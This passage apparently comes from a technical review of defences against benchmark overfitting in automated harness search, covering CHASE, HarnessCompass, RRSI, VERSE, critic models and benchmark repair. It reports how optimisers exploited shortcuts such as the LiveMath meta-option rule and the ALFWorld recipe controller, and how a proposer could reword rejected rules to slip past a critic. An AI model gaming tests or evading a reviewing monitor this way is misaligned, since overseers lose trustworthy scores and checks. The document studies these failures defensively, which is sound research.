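$$\Delta_b(H) = G_{\text{released}}(H) - G_b(H)$$

Both gains are measured against the starting harness in the same format. If a confusing new layout lowers both harnesses' scores by ten points, the gain is unchanged and the loss is zero. This distinguishes a harness that depends on the old format from a new format that is harder for both harnesses to read.

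Step 5 is necessary because the challenger also searches for a high score, and its best result is partly luck. Zhu and colleagues report both measurements for changes on OfficeQA, on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings:

| Benchmark | Format change | Gain lost on the challenger's tasks | Gain lost on the confirmation tasks | Archived? |
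|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | Search text moved into a nested field | 7.1 points | 14 points | Yes |
| OfficeQA | Passage boundaries moved ten lines later | 10.2 | 4.2 | No |
| FinanceBench | Tag stating an offset of +10 lines | 4.4 | −1.6 | No |
| FinanceBench | Tag stating an offset of −10 lines | 12.2 | 9.8 | Yes |
| FinanceBench | Table context placed after each table | 6.7 | 0.0 | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Bug report framed and output fields reversed | −16 | 16 | Yes |

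Confirmation rejected three of the six changes. The SWE-Bench Pro row is strange, because the change increased the harness's gain by 16 points on one set of ten tasks and reduced it by 16 on another set of ten. CHASE sent the change to confirmation only because the other option looked even worse for the challenger. With so few tasks, this looks more like noise than a shortcut.

### What CHASE kept and rejected on OfficeQA

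The five-point limit in step 2 applies to the drop in a harness's gain between formats, regardless of how much gain remains. In the second round, one candidate succeeded on 15 more of 98 attempts than the starting harness in the original format and on nine more in the archived format. CHASE rejected it because its lead shrank by six attempts. In the third round, CHASE accepted a candidate whose lead shrank by four attempts, from four in the original format to none in the archived format.

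The rejected harness therefore did better in both formats than the one CHASE kept. Its lead may have been partly luck, since the proposer had studied these questions. But a rule that ranked candidates by their smallest gain across formats would have ranked it above the one CHASE kept, and it would have passed the existing rule if it had lost two fewer attempts.

On the 76 final questions, the CHASE harness scored 68.9% in the original format, against 68.0% for the unoptimised starting harness. In the archived format it scored 68.0% against 64.5%, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.3 to 7.5 points. Zhu and colleagues also reversed the order of table columns, a change not used in the search, and both harnesses scored 67.1%. CHASE did not clearly improve on the starting harness on this benchmark, but it avoided a harness whose gain turned negative when a field was renamed.

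### Syn-Ledger, where the shortcuts are known

The best evidence for CHASE comes from Syn-Ledger, the accounting tasks with planted shortcuts. Each task asks for a calculation from twelve ledgers, two of which contain the required amounts. Five surface features help identify those two: the file name, the folder depth, the search rank, the record's position in the document, and the file format. For each feature, seven-eighths of the ledgers with the required amounts have the favourable form, such as a short file name. In the neutral version, none of the features helps identify them.

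| Harness | With planted shortcuts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.89% | 15.22% |
| Meta-Harness | 82.05% | 19.87% |
| HarnessCompass | 80.45% | 14.74% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% |
| Search with access to the neutral version | 83.01% | 32.69% |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% |

CHASE scored 6.4 points below HarnessEvolve on the original tasks but 20 points above it on the neutral ones (95% interval: 14.7 to 25.5). These scores cover 208 tasks with three attempts each, so the 20-point difference is unlikely to be chance, although it comes from only one search per method.

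CHASE even beat a search that chose its candidates by their neutral score. But that search also had to follow HarnessCompass's ban on task-specific edits, which CHASE did not, so the 5.6-point difference may be due more to the ban than to the challenger.

The neutral tasks are also harder in themselves, which probably accounts for part of the starting harness's fall. The executor may open files only six times per task, and each opening shows three of a document's six records. In three-quarters of the original tasks, both required documents have their amounts in the first half, so two openings can be enough. In the neutral version, one document always has its amounts in the second half, so the executor needs at least three openings and has fewer to spare for wrong guesses.

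Syn-Ledger is also a favourable test because its planted patterns are in features that CHASE is allowed to change. In a real benchmark, the pattern can be in a part that the challenger isn't allowed to change.

### The SWE-Bench Pro result

The final SWE-Bench Pro test used 21 tasks with five attempts each, which gives these counts out of 105:

| Harness | Original format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
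| Starting harness | 59 | 60 |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 |

CHASE leads the starting harness by 11.4 points in the original format, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 22.9. The intervals for its lead over HarnessEvolve include zero. Even individual scores are very uncertain because there are so few tasks. The interval for CHASE's 67.6% runs from 53% to 81%.

The design of the comparison also favours CHASE. Its proposer had information about the changed format and was required to keep its gain on that format, while HarnessEvolve had no earlier exposure to it. A format new to both methods would have been a fairer test.

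### What the theorems guarantee

Zhu and colleagues prove three theorems about CHASE. The first concerns a neutral benchmark, which can't be built directly because nobody knows all the shortcuts. If applying some of the archived changes in sequence would produce that benchmark, the loss measured in the archived formats gives an upper bound on how much of the gain would disappear on the neutral benchmark. The bound grows with the number of changes in the sequence and with any extra damage the changes do in combination.

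Developers of a real benchmark cannot check this condition. If the archive lacks a change that would remove the important pattern, the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

The sampling error is a problem too. For an archive of $m$ formats and $n$ test tasks, the theorem adds a margin to the measured loss of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4m/\alpha)}{n}}$$

and holds with probability at least $1-\alpha/2$. With OfficeQA's two formats and 76 questions, the margin at 95% confidence is 68 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 14,000 questions.

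The second theorem guarantees that the challenger eventually fails to confirm a change, provided that only a limited number of harnesses can differ much in their sensitivity to format. By the third theorem, no permitted change can then remove much more than the tolerated amount of gain. This holds only if the proposer and challenger each found the best possible answer on their own tasks, but the real challenger tests only two changes per round. The theory also calls for a confirmation threshold above 135 points for 24 questions, while the experiment used 7.5. The theorems explain why the loop is sensible, but they don't certify any of the harnesses in these experiments.

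### Banning task-specific edits

*HarnessCompass*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), restricts what the proposer may write. Its instructions forbid the names of particular tasks, tests or private functions, and code that looks for words found only in certain tasks. Every rule must include a condition that the executor can check on a new task. Before writing anything, the proposer must answer the question "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

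A second requirement is that code must perform an action, such as running a test or installing a missing package. Reminders belong in the prompt or memory, because code that decides when to show a reminder often relies on vague signals that many unrelated tasks share.

Zhang and colleagues searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 450, with GPT-5.4 as both proposer and executor:

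| Method | Rounds | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| The ban alone | 2 | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| The ban and feedback from the executor | 12 | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Full HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The ban alone did better than AHE on held-out tasks, using a tenth as many rounds. But when Zhang and colleagues also asked the executor what had hindered it, the search score rose by four points while the held-out score fell by 2.6 points. The ban therefore did not prevent overfitting on its own. A final step, which merges code edits with advice and drops redundant or doubtful ones, recovered the loss.

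All 500 tasks come from the same benchmark, so this experiment can't show whether the ban stops benchmark-wide shortcuts. The ban would probably allow the patch-size warning, which names no task or repository and has a clear condition.

On OfficeQA, Zhu and colleagues' version of HarnessCompass scored 64.0%, four points below the starting harness, and it was slightly worse on a separate set of 90 questions. Zhang and colleagues had developed the ban for code, and Zhu and colleagues had to adapt it to document questions, so this is not a replication of the original result. The Syn-Ledger result is more informative because the ban explicitly covered rules based on four of the five planted features: file-name length, folder depth, search rank and file format. The harness still scored no better than the starting one on the neutral tasks. Forbidding a shortcut doesn't give the proposer a better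 method or change patterns that the executor already follows.

### Limiting edits and cost

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer change any part of the harness but limits the number of separate edits in each candidate. The limit starts at three or four and falls to one by the end, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. The system also records what has failed and instructs the proposer to remove parts that have produced no gain for several rounds.

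Further rules decide which candidates can replace the current harness. Xia and colleagues first run the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies. A new candidate's score may not fall below the best so far by more than this variation. If the score improves by more than the variation, the candidate may also use more computation, in proportion to the gain. In the coding experiment, a candidate that passed seven more attempts could use up to 185% more tokens, and one that used 130% more was accepted.

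For office work, Xia and colleagues searched on 120 legal tasks and tested the result on three other benchmarks of professional work:

| Search | Legal search tasks | Average on the other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Restrictions on proposals only | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
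| Restrictions on acceptance only | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search did best on the search tasks but gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained only 1.1 points on the search tasks but 3.9 on the other benchmarks. Because those benchmarks have different tasks and graders, this is stronger evidence of a general improvement than a gain on a held-out split would be. Models grade all of those benchmarks, and a harness might be tuned to what model graders reward, but RRSI also gained 4.3 points on an unseen set of engineering problems graded by simulators and other automatic evaluators.

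Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since the RRSI harness uses 55% more tokens than the starting one. Xia and colleagues did not give the starting harness the same budget.

### Testing edits before submitting them

VERSE, by Wang, Ge and colleagues, lets the proposer test a draft edit on up to three training tasks before submitting it. A task counts as fixed only if it passes twice. The proposer can also replay a recorded failure, or change one step in it to see whether that step caused the failure.

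Drafts fixed a failing task they were meant to fix in only 17 of 170 evaluations. Proposers that could revise their own tools and instructions made better use of the results. In 34 of 81 evaluations, they checked for new failures by including a task that already worked, compared with 2 of 89 for other proposers.

VERSE with this self-revision beat the optimiser it was added to in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. Without self-revision, it was worse in eight of the 16. The tests seem to have contributed little on their own. Giving Meta-Harness a simple version of them raised its score from 39.2% to 39.8%, and removing them from a version of VERSE built on AHE lowered its score from 38.0% to 37.7%.

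These tests show whether an edit works, not why. A shortcut that reliably produces the right answer will pass twice.

### Having a second model reject candidates

A second model can check the reasons behind a program's score. Ishibashi and colleagues included such a model in their search system, Vesper, and used it to screen circle-packing programs. The model reads each program after it is scored, and Vesper bars any program the model rejects from becoming a parent of later ones. Otherwise, one program with an absurdly high score could pass its shortcut on to many descendants.

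RRSI has a similar critic, but it checks each edit before scoring and rejects those that contain task names, answers or benchmark-specific logic. Rejected edits are never scored, so they can't influence the proposer in later rounds through inflated scores.

Xia and colleagues did not test the critic separately, so its share of RRSI's success is unknown. The closest measurement is from Wang, Zhang and Shao's audit of tampering, where the cheaper model found about 75% of the harmful edits. That might be adequate for a single review, but a proposer can try again. If a critic catches a shortcut three times out of four and the proposer submits it in five rounds, the chance that it gets through at least once is

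$$1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76$$

This assumes that the critic's decisions are independent, but a critic may reject the same rule every time. A proposer may also reword a rejected rule until it looks like general advice.

### Repairing the benchmark

Repairing the benchmark protects everyone who uses it, while the other remedies have to work again for every new harness. Zhu and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified as an example. This revised coding benchmark rebuilds each repository as a single commit, so an executor can't find the fix in later commits.

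Benchmark makers can look for such patterns with baselines that should fail. One kind is given only part of each task, like the classifier that labelled sentence pairs without the captions. For a multiple-choice test, the simplest version lists every option that appears in more than one question and counts how often it is correct. In LiveMath's 35 search questions, the meta-option is correct 21 times out of 21. If it were correct as often as a random option, the chance of that would be $0.2^{21}$, or about two in a thousand trillion. The count takes seconds, but it has to be done after the last filtering step because filtering can change how often an option survives.

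Another baseline replaces the model with a function that returns an empty or random reply, then runs the whole harness. Any score above chance then comes from the harness rather than the model. A high score doesn't prove there is a shortcut, since a harness with a good calculator would also pass arithmetic tasks this way.

Removing LiveMath's pattern takes more work than finding it. If the makers only added the meta-option as a wrong answer to the 92 or so questions that lack it, it would still be correct in about 85 of 177 questions, or 48%. To bring that down to one in five, they would also have to restore the theorem as the correct answer in about 50 of those 85 questions and keep the meta-option as a wrong one.

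The meta-option would also need rewording. If the options include both the full theorem and a weaker true statement, the current wording is literally true of the weaker one. "None of the other options is the strongest provable result" would avoid this ambiguity. Deleting the meta-option would be simpler, but it would also remove the questions that strong models find hardest.

Changing a benchmark makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the original unchanged and publishing confirmed format changes beside it, each with its own column of results. An older system then needs only one more test run per column, which is 228 attempts on OfficeQA.

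A test set from another source can reveal a pattern that nobody has identified. When Zhu and colleagues ran CHASE's final OfficeQA harness on FinanceBench with a different model, it scored 73.2%, the same as the starting harness. This shows that nothing useful carried over to company filings, but it doesn't show a hidden shortcut, because the harness had barely improved on OfficeQA either.

### Which remedies would have caught LiveMath and ALFWorld

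Nobody has tried most of these remedies on the two clearest cases, but the published rules and code are enough to predict many of the results.

CHASE would probably have missed the LiveMath rule. The rule's code searches for a sentence, so shuffling the options doesn't affect it, and CHASE's validity checks don't allow changes to the question, which should include the text of the options. CHASE has a better chance on ALFWorld because it can allow interface changes such as renaming commands, which would remove nearly all of the controller's 100-point gain. But it can't rename the commands if the benchmark's makers guarantee their names.

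RRSI's limits would have favoured both shortcuts, and only the critic could have stopped them. The LiveMath rule is a single edit that raises the score and saves model calls. The ALFWorld controller is too long for one edit, but the search could have added its recipes a few at a time, with each addition reducing the cost.

| Remedy | LiveMath rule | ALFWorld controller | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
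| Reading the harness | Caught | Caught | A reviewer's time for every harness |
| CHASE | Probably missed | Caught if command names may change | 2.4 times the tokens of HarnessCompass on OfficeQA |
| HarnessCompass's ban | Might catch the code, probably not the advice | Unclear, since the recipes work on new games | Good rules that happen to name something specific |
| RRSI's limits, without the critic | Missed | Missed | Smaller gains on the search tasks |
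| VERSE's tests | Missed | Missed | 2% to 7% of all executor runs during the search |
| Counting recurring options | Caught | Does not apply | Almost nothing |
| Replacing the model with random replies | Caught, with about 54% against 60.5% | Caught, with no change in the score | One test run without a model |
| A test set from another source | Caught if it lacks the option | Caught if people wrote the requests | Finding or writing the tasks |

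The two baselines are the easiest checks in the table to run, and together they catch both cases. They would not have caught the patch-size warning, because it has no recurring answer to count and a coding harness without a model fixes no bugs with or without it. Testing the warning requires bugs with long fixes, and someone has to suspect the warning before they know to collect those bugs.

Human-written descriptions of the ALFRED tasks already provide much of the material for a differently built ALFWorld test, and running the controller on them would take almost no resources.
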